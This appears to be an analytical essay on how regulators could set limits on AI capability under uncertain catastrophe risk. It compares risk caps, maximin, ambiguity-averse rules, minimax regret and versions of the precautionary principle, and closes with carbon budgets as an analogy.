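The AI Futures Project bases its example cap, 1% existential risk per company per month, on what a government could achieve. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk. The project supposes that AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and that this period carries a 75% chance of AI takeover if development runs at full speed. It thinks regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing 40% among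 three companies and 18 months gives roughly 1% per company per month.

The project itself calls a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe "enormously high". Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the aviation ceiling. A company that ran this risk for 18 months would have a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three such companies together would have a 42% chance. If the cap slowed development to 30 months, the totals would rise to 26% and 60%, because the cap allows another 1% risk every month.

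### Whether safety research can keep up

A company can meet a monthly cap on the chance of ruin by slowing down, by making its models safer, or both. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out how effective safety research must be for a government to promise both a cap and a limit on delays. Gan models a developer that divides a growing supply of computing among customers, capability research and safety research. The cap is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. No advance may arrive more than 12 months late, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

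Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the danger of every later model by e⁻ˢ. Without it, the last model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. Nobody knows how long a halving takes. Gan bases a central estimate on the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Under that estimate, with all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the central estimate, no policy can keep the danger under the cap without exceeding the permitted delay.

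That minimum leaves no computing for building the models. Gan describes a policy that leaves some, and it works if productivity is at least 69% of the central estimate. The developer puts all its computing into safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. By then the supply of computing has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. With productivity at 69% of the central estimate, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services.

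Gan presents these figures as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates. They also depend on early safety research still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, the policy needs research to be more productive than the central estimate. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, one rule Gan tests, which reserves most computing for customers and safety work, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

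The cap alone guarantees little, since a developer that stayed right at 4.9% a month for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed with no cap. The total risk under Gan's policy is as low as 8% only because the monthly risk stays far below the cap for most of the period. A constant monthly cap would have to be about 0.35% to guarantee a total of at most 10%, and by Gan's formula the minimum productivity would then rise from 57% to about 95% of the central estimate. For a total of at most 1%, the cap would have to be about 0.03% a month. The first model in the scenario, which fully automates software engineering, starts with a risk of 0.24% a month even if nobody develops it further, so under that cap the developer would have to stop before building it.

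## Setting the limit when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A regulator who sets a ceiling on the chance of ruin doesn't have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, but still has to estimate how likely it is. In the ten-step example, a 1% ceiling gives a limit of 0.1 steps only because the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and nobody has good evidence for a claim like that about AI. A regulator who distrusts the probabilities can set a limit without them, or use several sets of probabilities and look for a limit that does tolerably well under each.

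### Planning for the nearest threshold

*Maximin* uses no probabilities. The regulator finds the worst possible outcome under each limit, then picks the limit whose worst outcome is least bad. In the moderate ten-step case, a developer who advances at all might cross the threshold just before reaching the limit and lose 4 units. A developer who stays at 0 loses nothing, so the regulator sets the limit at 0, which leaves a safety margin of 5 steps to the median.

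Only evidence about the nearest possible threshold can change this limit. If researchers rule out every location below 2, the limit rises to 2, because the developer is sure to gain 2 units by advancing that far but could still lose 4 by going further. Maximin also avoids the choice of scale that changed the time-horizon limit almost sevenfold. If METR's judgement about two routes to AI takeover held for every route, no catastrophe could begin below a time horizon of 20 hours, and the limit would be 20 hours whether people measured the horizon in hours or in doublings.

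The drawback of maximin is that it depends only on the worst case. It sets the limit at 0 whether crossing the threshold loses 20 units or a hundredth of a unit, and whether each safe step gains one unit or a million. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, advancing by a thousandth of a step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of crossing it, and maximin rules out even that.

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975, after the philosopher John Rawls had used it to defend a theory of justice. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises the economists' objection that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while the other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of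 one just short of terrible. Someone following maximin would choose the second option, because its worst outcome is slightly less bad.

Sunstein thinks this complaint is misdirected, because it relies on known odds, while the case for maximin concerns choices where nobody has any. He accepts that it has some force when people know that the chance of disaster lies in a low, narrow range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that anyone ever lacks probabilities, since people's choices reveal the odds they implicitly assign. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He doubts that anybody could justify picking 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

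Sunstein's own main worry is how much a society would give up by following maximin. It might face a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown odds. Under maximin, it could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic, and 90% likely. Eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He would use maximin when it prevents something much worse than the alternative's worst outcome and requires giving up little, which is close to a condition the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets for using the rule.

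A regulator can make that comparison without probabilities. In the severe case, stopping at 0 gives up to 10 units away to avoid a possible loss of 20, which looks like a reasonable use of maximin. In the moderate case, it gives up to 10 units away to avoid a loss of 4.

Maximin may also give no reason to choose one limit over another. Sunstein warns that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. If humanity could die out from another cause while it waits for safer AI, the worst outcome is extinction under every limit, and maximin fails in the same way as a zero ceiling on ruin.

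### Preferring odds that are better known

Sunstein thinks that in most real problems, we know something about the odds but not exactly what they are. For example, regulators might be confident that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5% but unable to narrow it further. Economists who study such choices usually start from a puzzle about urns that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

One urn contains equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Most people offered a prize for drawing red prefer the urn with known contents, and they still prefer it when the prize is for drawing blue. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, explains why this is inconsistent with standard theory. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red seems to believe that less than half its balls are red. That belief implies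 that more than half are blue, so the same person should choose the unknown urn when betting on blue.

This dislike of unknown odds is called *ambiguity aversion*, and it might be a simple mistake. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) tested that in the laboratory. Participants misunderstood parts of the problem, but when the experimenters explained it more clearly, their choices moved towards ambiguity aversion. This suggests that they found the preference reasonable on reflection and weren't merely confused, though a government could still be wrong to act on it.

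Farber's defence seems stronger for AI than for urns. People in a laboratory know that every ball is red or blue. Outside the laboratory, if two models of the same situation have completely different implications, probably nobody understands the situation, and the truth may match neither model. If one expert places the AI threshold a few steps away and another places it far off, their disagreement is evidence of how little the experts know, and averaging their estimates discards that evidence.

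### Taking the worst of several distributions

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned ambiguity aversion into a decision rule that applies maximin to expected values instead of outcomes. The regulator lists the probability distributions worth taking seriously, calculates the expected value of each limit under each distribution, and picks the limit whose lowest expected value is highest.

In the ten-step example, suppose the regulator is willing to spread the threshold's probability evenly from 0 to some endpoint, u, but knows only that u is between 6 and 10. A developer who goes to x has a chance x/u of crossing the threshold, which would cost the x units gained and a further 4. So

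expected value = x − x(x + 4)/u

| Limit | Expected value if u = 6 | If u = 8 | If u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Every limit above 0 does worst when u is 6, so the regulator can ignore the other distributions and choose the best limit for u = 6, which is 1. At that limit, the chance of crossing the threshold is between 10% and 17%. Since the median could be from 3 to 5, the safety margin is between 2 and 4 steps.

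A limit of 1 allows more than maximin does, but it still depends heavily on the most pessimistic distribution in the list. The limit falls to 0 if the regulator also allows for the possibility that u is 4, or adds the Lindy curve, for which the best limit was already 0. A regulator who includes every school of thought can therefore end up with the same limit as someone who uses no probabilities.

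The *smooth model* of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji is less extreme. The regulator weights each distribution by how plausible it seems, calculates a limit's expected value under each one, and then applies a function that makes a drop from a low expected value count for more than an equal drop from a high one. The best limit is the one with the highest weighted average of the results.

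Suppose u is either 6 or 10, with equal weight, and the function is −e^(−aV), where a larger value of a means stronger aversion to ambiguity.

| Aversion to ambiguity | Limit |
|---|---|
| None | 1.75 |
| Moderate (a = 1) | 1.51 |
| Strong (a = 5) | 1.15 |
| Approaching infinity | 1.00 |

A regulator with no aversion to ambiguity averages the two distributions. As aversion grows, the answer approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Economists often apply both models to the same problem. *Hedging Ambiguity with Pro-Social Preferences* (Heal and Lucchetta, 2026) applies them to green investments whose financial returns are more ambiguous than their social benefits.

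The smooth model requires a decision-maker to weight the possible probability distributions, and Farber doubts that anyone can do this when the distributions are themselves unknown. For government agencies, he prefers a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Officials would ask what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst is and how pessimistic to be. He likes that politicians and the public could understand these questions and argue about the answers.

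That simplicity is dangerous here, because the result depends on whether officials apply the weights to expected values or to outcomes. If they apply them to expected values, with three-quarters on u = 6 and a quarter on u = 10, they get a sensible limit of 1.33. If they apply them to outcomes, the worst outcome of any advance is −4, while the best outcome improves with every step, so the best choice under this rule is either to stay at 0 or to go all the way to 10. With 70% of the weight on the worst outcome, going to 10 scores 0.2 and staying at 0 scores 0. Officials who think of themselves as pessimists would therefore go to 10, which is certain to cross the threshold if its location is evenly spread over the ten steps.

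### When ambiguity aversion makes a planner less careful

Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, show that someone who dislikes ambiguity would not always keep further away from a threshold whose location is ambiguous. The planner in their climate model is averse to ambiguity about the tipping point, and this aversion changes the carbon tax through two channels.

One channel is the effect of emissions on the chance of crossing the threshold. When that chance is small, an ambiguity-averse planner gives the bad outcome extra weight and pays more to avoid it. When the chance is large, the planner may pay less and keep the money for afterwards, because spending it on emissions cuts would leave the world poorer if the crossing happened anyway.

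The other channel is the difference between the harm that emissions do before a crossing and the harm they do after it. Lemoine and Traeger explained in their 2012 working paper, an early version of this work, that this difference needn't encourage caution even without ambiguity aversion. By analogy, an indebted government that borrows more makes a debt crisis more likely, and the extra debt is usually more expensive at crisis interest rates. But if the government expects its creditors to write off part of the debt in a crisis, as Greece's did in 2011, each extra euro of borrowing costs it less.

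Ambiguity aversion has two opposing effects on the tax through this channel. The planner gives more weight to the harm that emissions would do after a crossing, which raises the tax, and less weight to the harm they would do without a crossing, which lowers it. In the climate model, the second effect is often larger.

Overall, the planner raises the tax, because the chance of crossing in any one year is small and the first channel dominates. But the increase is small. In the 2012 version, even extreme aversion to ambiguity raised the best carbon tax for 2015 by only 6% with a tipping point of medium strength. The tax for 2050 rose by 12% if the tipping point made the climate more sensitive and by 7% if it weakened the absorption of carbon dioxide. Peak warming changed by less than 0.2°C.

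The planner's beliefs about the range of possible thresholds affected the tax more than the degree of aversion did. The 2015 tax varied by less than $2 per ton across all the degrees of aversion that Lemoine and Traeger tried. When they lowered the highest possible threshold from 4.27°C to 3°C, the tax for the strongest tipping points rose from about $14 to as much as $16.50.

Those results probably understate the effect of ambiguity aversion on an AI limit. The climate planner expects the economy to keep functioning after the crossing, so it makes sense to save for that period. If crossing the AI threshold killed everyone, money saved by taking fewer precautions would be useless, and a high chance of crossing would no longer be a reason to spend less on avoiding it.

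### Minimising regret

The decision theorist Leonard Savage objected to maximin because it considers only the worst cases. In 1951 he proposed an alternative, *minimax regret* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). *Regret* is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in hindsight. Under minimax regret, the regulator picks the limit whose largest possible regret is smallest.

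The economists Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye later developed the rule for public policy. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, minimax methods have been the most common approach in theoretical work on policy choice since a 2004 paper by Manski.

An example adapted from Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows how minimax regret differs from maximin. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures between 40% and 90%. Maximin favours A because its worst case is 50%, compared with 40% for B. Minimax regret favours B because its cure rate can fall short of A's by at most 10 percentage points, while A's can fall short of B's by as much as 40.

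If the doctor can divide the patients, then under minimax regret the doctor gives B to 80% of them, which limits the largest regret to 8 points. Regulators can't hedge like this against an AI catastrophe that would affect everyone, because if four developers stay well back from the threshold and a fifth crosses it, all five suffer.

In the ten-step example, a developer who stops at x has two ways to be badly wrong. The threshold might be at 10, in which case stopping at x gave up 10 − x units. Or it might be just short of x. The developer could then have stopped safely with almost x units but lost L instead, for a regret of x + L. Going further reduces the regret of stopping too soon and increases the regret of crossing, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

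10 − x = x + L

The expected-value rule led to the same equation for an even spread, so the moderate limit is again 3, where the largest regret is 7. This agreement is specific to this set-up. With the exponential distribution, the expected-value rule gives a limit of 1, but minimax regret gives none. That distribution has no farthest point, so the possible regret from stopping anywhere is infinite.

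Even when there is a farthest point, the limit depends heavily on where that point is. If the threshold could be as far away as 20, and developers could get that far, the equation becomes 20 − x = x + 4 and the limit rises to 8, even if the extra locations are unlikely. A regulator might put a 99% chance on the first ten steps, spread evenly, and 1% on everything beyond. Developers who went up to the limit of 8 would then have a 79% chance of crossing the threshold.

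| Case | Maximin | Worst of the even spreads | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Moderate, nothing below 2 is possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate, farthest threshold is 20 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The middle column uses spreads that end anywhere from 6 to 10, or to 20 in the third row.)

Someone who wants a looser limit should therefore look for evidence against a nearby threshold if the regulator uses maximin, but argue that a distant threshold is possible if the regulator uses minimax regret. Even in the severe case, the two rules' agreement depends on how far away the threshold could be. If the farthest possible threshold is 30, minimax regret raises the limit from 0 to 5.

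Dominitz and Manski accept that decisions can vary markedly with the list of possibilities. A list can be too short because it excludes possibilities without evidence, or too long because it includes ones that the evidence rules out. They think a good list comes from combining data with believable assumptions, and they admit that "believable" is hard to define. For AI, the list would have to come from the same sparse evidence that made the probabilities hard to trust, although a regulator needs less evidence to defend a range than a full probability distribution.

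Minimax regret also brings back the choice of scale, in a different form. Suppose the threshold lies between time horizons of 20 and 2,000 hours, and crossing it would cause an extra loss equal to 40% of everything there is to gain in that range. The limit is then three-tenths of the way along the range, which is 80 hours if each doubling of the time horizon is worth the same and 614 hours if each hour is. People can at least investigate this disagreement, because it concerns what capabilities are worth, and users already pay for models with different time horizons.

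Minimising regret isn't always the more permissive policy. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), climate economists have used the rule since at least 2012, when Iverson applied it to the DICE model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares each emissions policy with the best one under a range of model structures and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. That policy cuts emissions faster, as the title indicates. In the ten-step example, minimax regret leads to an immediate stop if the loss from crossing is at least as large as the developer's total possible gain.

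### Options that nobody chooses

Critics of minimax regret object that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the regulator in the moderate case can set the limit only at 0 or 3. Setting it at 0 could forgo 3 units, while setting it at 3 could lose 4, so the regulator chooses 0. Somebody then proposes a limit of 8 as a third option.

| Limit | Largest regret if the options are 0 and 3 | Largest regret if the options are 0, 3 and 8 |
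|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | not available | 7 |

Adding a limit of 8 to the options makes the regulator prefer 3 to 0, even though it rejects 8 and nothing about the threshold or the two original limits has changed. A company that wanted a limit of 3 could therefore get it by asking for 8.

A defender can reply that the new option is relevant. Once the regulator knows that 8 is achievable, stopping at 0 could mean giving up 8 units rather than 3. Dominitz and Manski see it as a strength of the rule that regret measures how far a choice might fall short of the best one available, and on that view the available choices should matter. This reply is convincing when the new option is real, but less so when a company proposes a limit only to make another look moderate. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every level developers could physically reach, whether or not anyone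 has proposed it. In the ten-step example, that gives the limit of 3 calculated above.

The list of options matters just as much in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), which applies minimax regret directly to AI. Here the regulator is uncertain about how well safety research works, not about where a threshold lies. Before finding out, the regulator has to set the shares of a developer's computing that go to capability research, safety research and customers. Delays are still limited to 12 months, as in Gan's study of risk caps, and customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would receive during 18 months of full-speed development.

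Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research might work. For example, it might be more or less productive, its results might stop protecting people as models get stronger, or it might also speed up capabilities. For each possibility, Gan finds the fixed split that would make catastrophe least likely if that possibility were true. The regret of any other split is how many percentage points it adds to that minimum chance of catastrophe.

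If customers can use all the computing that capability research frees up when development ends, the split with the smallest worst regret gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. Its worst regret is 5.9 points. If customers can't use the extra computing, the best split cuts capability research further, to 41%, and the worst regret is 4.9 points.

In the first of these scenarios, all the regret comes from cases where safety work also speeds up capabilities. In those cases, more safety research would delay AI less and take less service away from customers, so a regulator who knew this could justify more of it. Learning in advance whether safety work has this side effect would remove all 5.9 points of regret, while learning whether safety research is weak would remove none. A regulator with limited time for research should therefore study the side effect first.

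But a split with a small regret can still carry a very large risk. The same split leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe in Gan's central case, compared with 75% at full speed. If danger continues at its full rate after development ends, the chance is over 99%, yet the regret is zero to two decimal places, because no permitted split has a noticeably lower chance of catastrophe. The options don't include stopping development. If they did, and stopping carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the regret when danger continues at its full rate would be 89 points.

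## Applying the precautionary principle

Environmental regulators have long had to make decisions about harms of unknown probability. Many rely on the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, these rules were partly motivated by regret over cases such as asbestos, where proof of the link with lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage. A call to stop AI development far below an unknown threshold looks like the same kind of rule, but the size of the safety margin depends on the version of the principle.

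### No excuse, burden of proof, duty to prevent

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". Under a similar rule for AI, a government couldn't refuse to set a limit merely because nobody had proved that a threshold exists. But Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with this wording, provided they don't give uncertainty as their reason. An AI company, for example, could comply without changing anything it does if it gave competition as its reason.

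A more demanding version of the principle came out of the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. Proponents must meet some standard of evidence, but they don't have to prove absolute safety. This gives companies a reason to investigate possible harms, whereas they have a reason not to look if they may proceed until somebody else proves harm. An AI developer would need to produce evidence such as METR's 2025 judgement that a time horizon of 20 hours was too short for two routes to catastrophe.

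The strictest version of the precautionary principle requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: the damage that triggers it, the evidence required and the remedy. A regulator can't derive an AI limit from the principle until all three are specific.

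| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy | Missing for an AI limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Any cost-effective measure | How much evidence, and which measure |
| Burden of proof on the proponent | Any threat to health or the environment | Some sign of a threat | The proponent must show safety | The standard of proof |
| Duty to prevent | Any possible harm | Speculation is enough | Regulation, even if costly | A point at which to stop |

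The last gap is serious because, as Turner and Hartzell observe, people can nearly always think of one more precaution. In the ten-step example, a regulator who must prevent harm without considering costs can cut the limit from 3 to 2, 1 and then 0.1, since each cut makes a crossing less likely. Requiring precautions to be cost-effective would stop this series of cuts, but the regulator would then need to know what each cut is worth, and the principle was meant for cases where nobody knows that. Turner and Hartzell found no way to make the principle more precise without making it less plausible.

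### Gardiner's four conditions

Stephen Gardiner's answer was to restrict the principle to cases where extreme caution is clearly reasonable. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between two options. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Under Gardiner's "core" principle, regulators follow maximin, but only if:

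- they have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- every outcome they consider is realistic

AI fits the condition about probabilities fairly well, since experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction and hardly anyone has estimated where the threshold lies. Sunstein concedes that Gardiner's principle may apply only to exotic cases, because complete ignorance is rare in regulation, but he adds that we face some of those cases now.

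Extinction is unacceptable, but the precautionary principle also requires that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable outcome. A halt in AI development can't guarantee that humanity survives wars and engineered diseases.

The requirement that a threat be realistic determines the limit. A threat can be realistic without being probable, if it is coherent and resembles things that have happened. The comparison with nuclear fission may be enough to make it realistic that a threshold exists somewhere, but it doesn't make every location realistic. Under maximin, the limit stays at 0 unless a regulator can dismiss the nearest locations as unrealistic.

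Most of the disagreement about applying the principle to AI concerns the condition that there is little to gain. Gardiner thought climate change met this condition even though stabilising emissions would be expensive, because the world economy could manage the cost and the potential damage was much larger. AI seems to meet it by the same standard. A world that stops advancing AI keeps the AI it has, goes on getting richer by other means and can resume later, so it mainly loses time. Extinction would take away everything, including AI's future benefits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger reading by Aldred, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them.

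Sunstein doubts that even climate policy meets the condition that people care little about what they give up, because rapid emissions cuts would probably raise energy prices and increase poverty and unemployment. For AI, the best argument that a halt fails this condition concerns medicine. As Bostrom's surgery comparison illustrates, a halt guarantees death for someone with a fatal illness, who cares a great deal about a cure and will not live to benefit if development resumes.

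Both arguments seem right, but about different benefits. Further AI progress would bring little gain, in Gardiner's sense, if it mostly made comfortable people richer, but a large gain if it saved people who are dying now. Suppose the first three steps of the ten-step example bring cures for most fatal diseases and the other seven bring only wealth. Gardiner's principle then doesn't apply to the first three steps, because people care a great deal about the gains. It does apply to the other seven, so a developer who reached step 3 safely would have to stop there. Another rule would be needed to decide whether to go even that far.

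In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel makes a different objection, that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When precaution requires giving up almost nothing and is sure to prevent catastrophe, rules that usually conflict all lead to the same choice, so the easy case gives no guidance about the hard ones. The ten-step example shows the same pattern. In the severe case, maximin and minimax regret both give a limit of 0. In the moderate case, where the possible gains are larger than the extra loss from catastrophe, maximin gives 0 and minimax regret gives 3.

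### When the precaution is dangerous too

Manson objected to the version of the principle that requires action whenever catastrophe is merely possible. Turner and Hartzell explain the objection by comparing it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, a ban on advanced AI might lead to catastrophe by leaving humanity defenceless against an engineered plague.

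Sunstein (2008) argues in *Precautions & nature* that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids creating risks "condemns the very steps that it requires". It forbids acting, not acting and everything in between, and appears to give guidance only to people who ignore some of the risks.

Defenders answer that this objection assumes any risk is enough to trigger the principle and that the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions cover only serious harm, and in cases like asbestos the dangers were far from equal. With AI, the balance of dangers depends on how long a halt lasts and how large the other risks are. Suppose a halt would give researchers time to remove a 10% risk of extinction from AI. If other causes carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, a ten-year halt exposes humanity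 to a risk of about 1%, and precaution clearly favours the halt. If they carry a 0.5% annual risk and the halt lasts 20 years, the exposure is 9.5%, and precaution favours neither side.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. One says that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Governments could do this for AI by registering large computing clusters and agreeing on a procedure for shutting them down, before deciding whether to stop anything. This would help only if they could recognise the danger in time to act.

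The other principle covers catastrophes, and Farber describes three grades of it. Regulators should at least take very unlikely catastrophes into account. Often they should also add a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, with a width that depends on its cost. Sometimes they should try to eliminate the worst case.

The middle grade refers directly to a safety margin. Like the expected-value rule, it allows a narrower margin when each forgone step is worth more. Without probabilities, though, a regulator can't tell how much protection comes from forgoing each step, and Sunstein's principle doesn't specify how to weigh that protection against the value given up.

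Despite these doubts, Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, ended the 2024 essay by endorsing strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, where waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he wrote, "so be it". But he also warned regulators not to lose sight of the best case, which may promise "miracles".

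### Steel's test applied to two AI limits

Steel thinks strong precaution can avoid contradicting itself if it meets a requirement of *consistency*, meaning that the standard used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Ignoring far-fetched threats isn't enough to ensure this, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may be as strong as the evidence for the threat it addresses. Among consistent precautions, regulators should choose the least costly, which Steel calls *efficiency*. A precaution that meets both requirements is proportionate to the threat.

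To apply the test, a regulator chooses a safety target and treats any failure to meet it as the harm to avoid. The regulator then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence under which the precaution doesn't rule itself out. The regulator can try the test on a ban on AI more capable than today's best models, and on a limit well below that level, such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the target is to avoid human extinction and a mere possibility counts as evidence, both measures fail because of the engineered plague. The regulator must therefore require stronger evidence, perhaps a mechanism that researchers can describe in detail and partly measure. The AI threat arguably meets that standard, since METR already tracks how much AI speeds up AI research. The plague scenario is a weaker objection to a halt because it requires a disease that could kill everyone and that only more capable AI could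 stop, so both measures pass under the stricter standard.

Other targets give different results. Many people who worry about AI also want to prevent a permanent loss of human freedom, which a surveillance state built to enforce a limit might cause. The huge clusters used for frontier training are easy to spot, but inspectors enforcing a much lower limit would have to watch far smaller ones. If the target is to avoid anything that leads to a million deaths, it could rule out even a ban above the frontier. About 62 million people die each year, so if more capable AI would prevent 2% of those deaths, each year of the ban would lead to more than 1.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented.

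| Safety target | Ban above today's frontier | Limit well below it |
|---|---|---|
| No human extinction | Passes, if bare possibility isn't enough | Passes on the same condition |
| No permanent loss of freedom | Probably passes | Doubtful, because enforcement is more intrusive |
| Nothing that costs a million lives | Fails, if AI would soon save many lives | Fails on the same condition |

For a regulator that aims to avoid extinction, efficiency favours banning only AI above today's frontier, because a lower limit would also restrict AI of a kind that people already use without catastrophe. But this holds only if the higher limit works. If the limit is set in terms of compute, better algorithms would soon let developers train more capable models without breaking it, whereas a cap a hundred times lower would keep new models below today's frontier for a few years. On Steel's test, then, the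 case for going well below the frontier depends on inspectors being unable to stop research on better algorithms. If they could stop it, the higher limit would work as well as the lower one and restrict less.

Efficiency also means that slower development, as Amodei proposes, would be preferable to both measures if it met the target, but nobody knows whether it would. Steel adds that regulators shouldn't compare costs in a way that makes uncertainty a reason for continual delay, so they would have to choose a measure before they knew whether slower development would meet the target.

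### How much proof to require

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on developers who want to advance. They have to offer evidence that the next advance is safe enough, and can't rely on the fact that nobody has located the threshold. This changes how far they may advance even if everyone agrees on the acceptable risk. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to some endpoint, and experts disagree about the endpoint. Developers who bear the burden of proof must use the nearest endpoint the experts defend, whereas they could use the farthest if critics had to prove that the risk is too high.

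| Acceptable risk | Range of endpoints | Limit if critics must prove danger | Limit if developers must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 to 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 to 20 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 6 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The burden of proof matters more when experts disagree more. Shifting it to developers cuts the limit by 40% when the endpoints are 6 and 10, and by 80% when they are 4 and 20. But moving from a 10% risk to a 1% risk cuts the limit by 90% in both cases. The precautionary principle doesn't determine which risk is acceptable, so it doesn't settle how wide the margin should be.

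Toxicologists usually set an acceptable dose for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The division allows for uncertainties such as the difference between animals and humans. A regulator who applied this factor to AI would have no equivalent of the animal dose to divide, because people have already lived with today's models and the uncertainty is about more capable ones that nobody has tried.

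## How climate science sets margins for carbon and tipping points

Climate scientists also have to set limits for conditions that no civilisation has lived through, such as 2°C of global warming, and that they cannot first test on another planet. They still publish limits in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂), with the chance that each will keep warming below a chosen temperature.

### How a carbon budget works

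A *carbon budget* is the amount of CO₂ that people can still emit with a stated chance of staying below a given level of warming. Scientists can calculate it because warming is almost proportional to all the CO₂ that people have ever emitted, as climate scientists explained on their blog RealClimate in 2021. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C, according to the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

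Take the budget for 1.5°C at the start of 2026. Human activity had warmed the world by 1.24°C on average over the previous ten years, which left 0.26°C. Other gases such as methane, together with the loss of polluting particles that cool the planet, will probably add 0.10°C, leaving 0.16°C for CO₂. Dividing by the warming per tonne turns that into about 360 billion tonnes. But this counts from the middle of the ten years, and people had emitted 213 billion tonnes since then. Scientists subtract those, and another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost:

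0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 − 220 ≈ 136 billion tonnes

The published carbon budget is 130 billion tonnes of CO2. It gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, because it uses the central estimate of warming per tonne. To get a better chance, scientists assume that each tonne causes more warming, which shrinks the budget.

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget from 2020 (billion tonnes) | Budget from 2026 (billion tonnes) | Same chance in the ten-step example |
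|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 130 | Limit of 5.0, margin of 0 |
| 67% | 400 | 80 | Limit of 3.3, margin of 1.7 |
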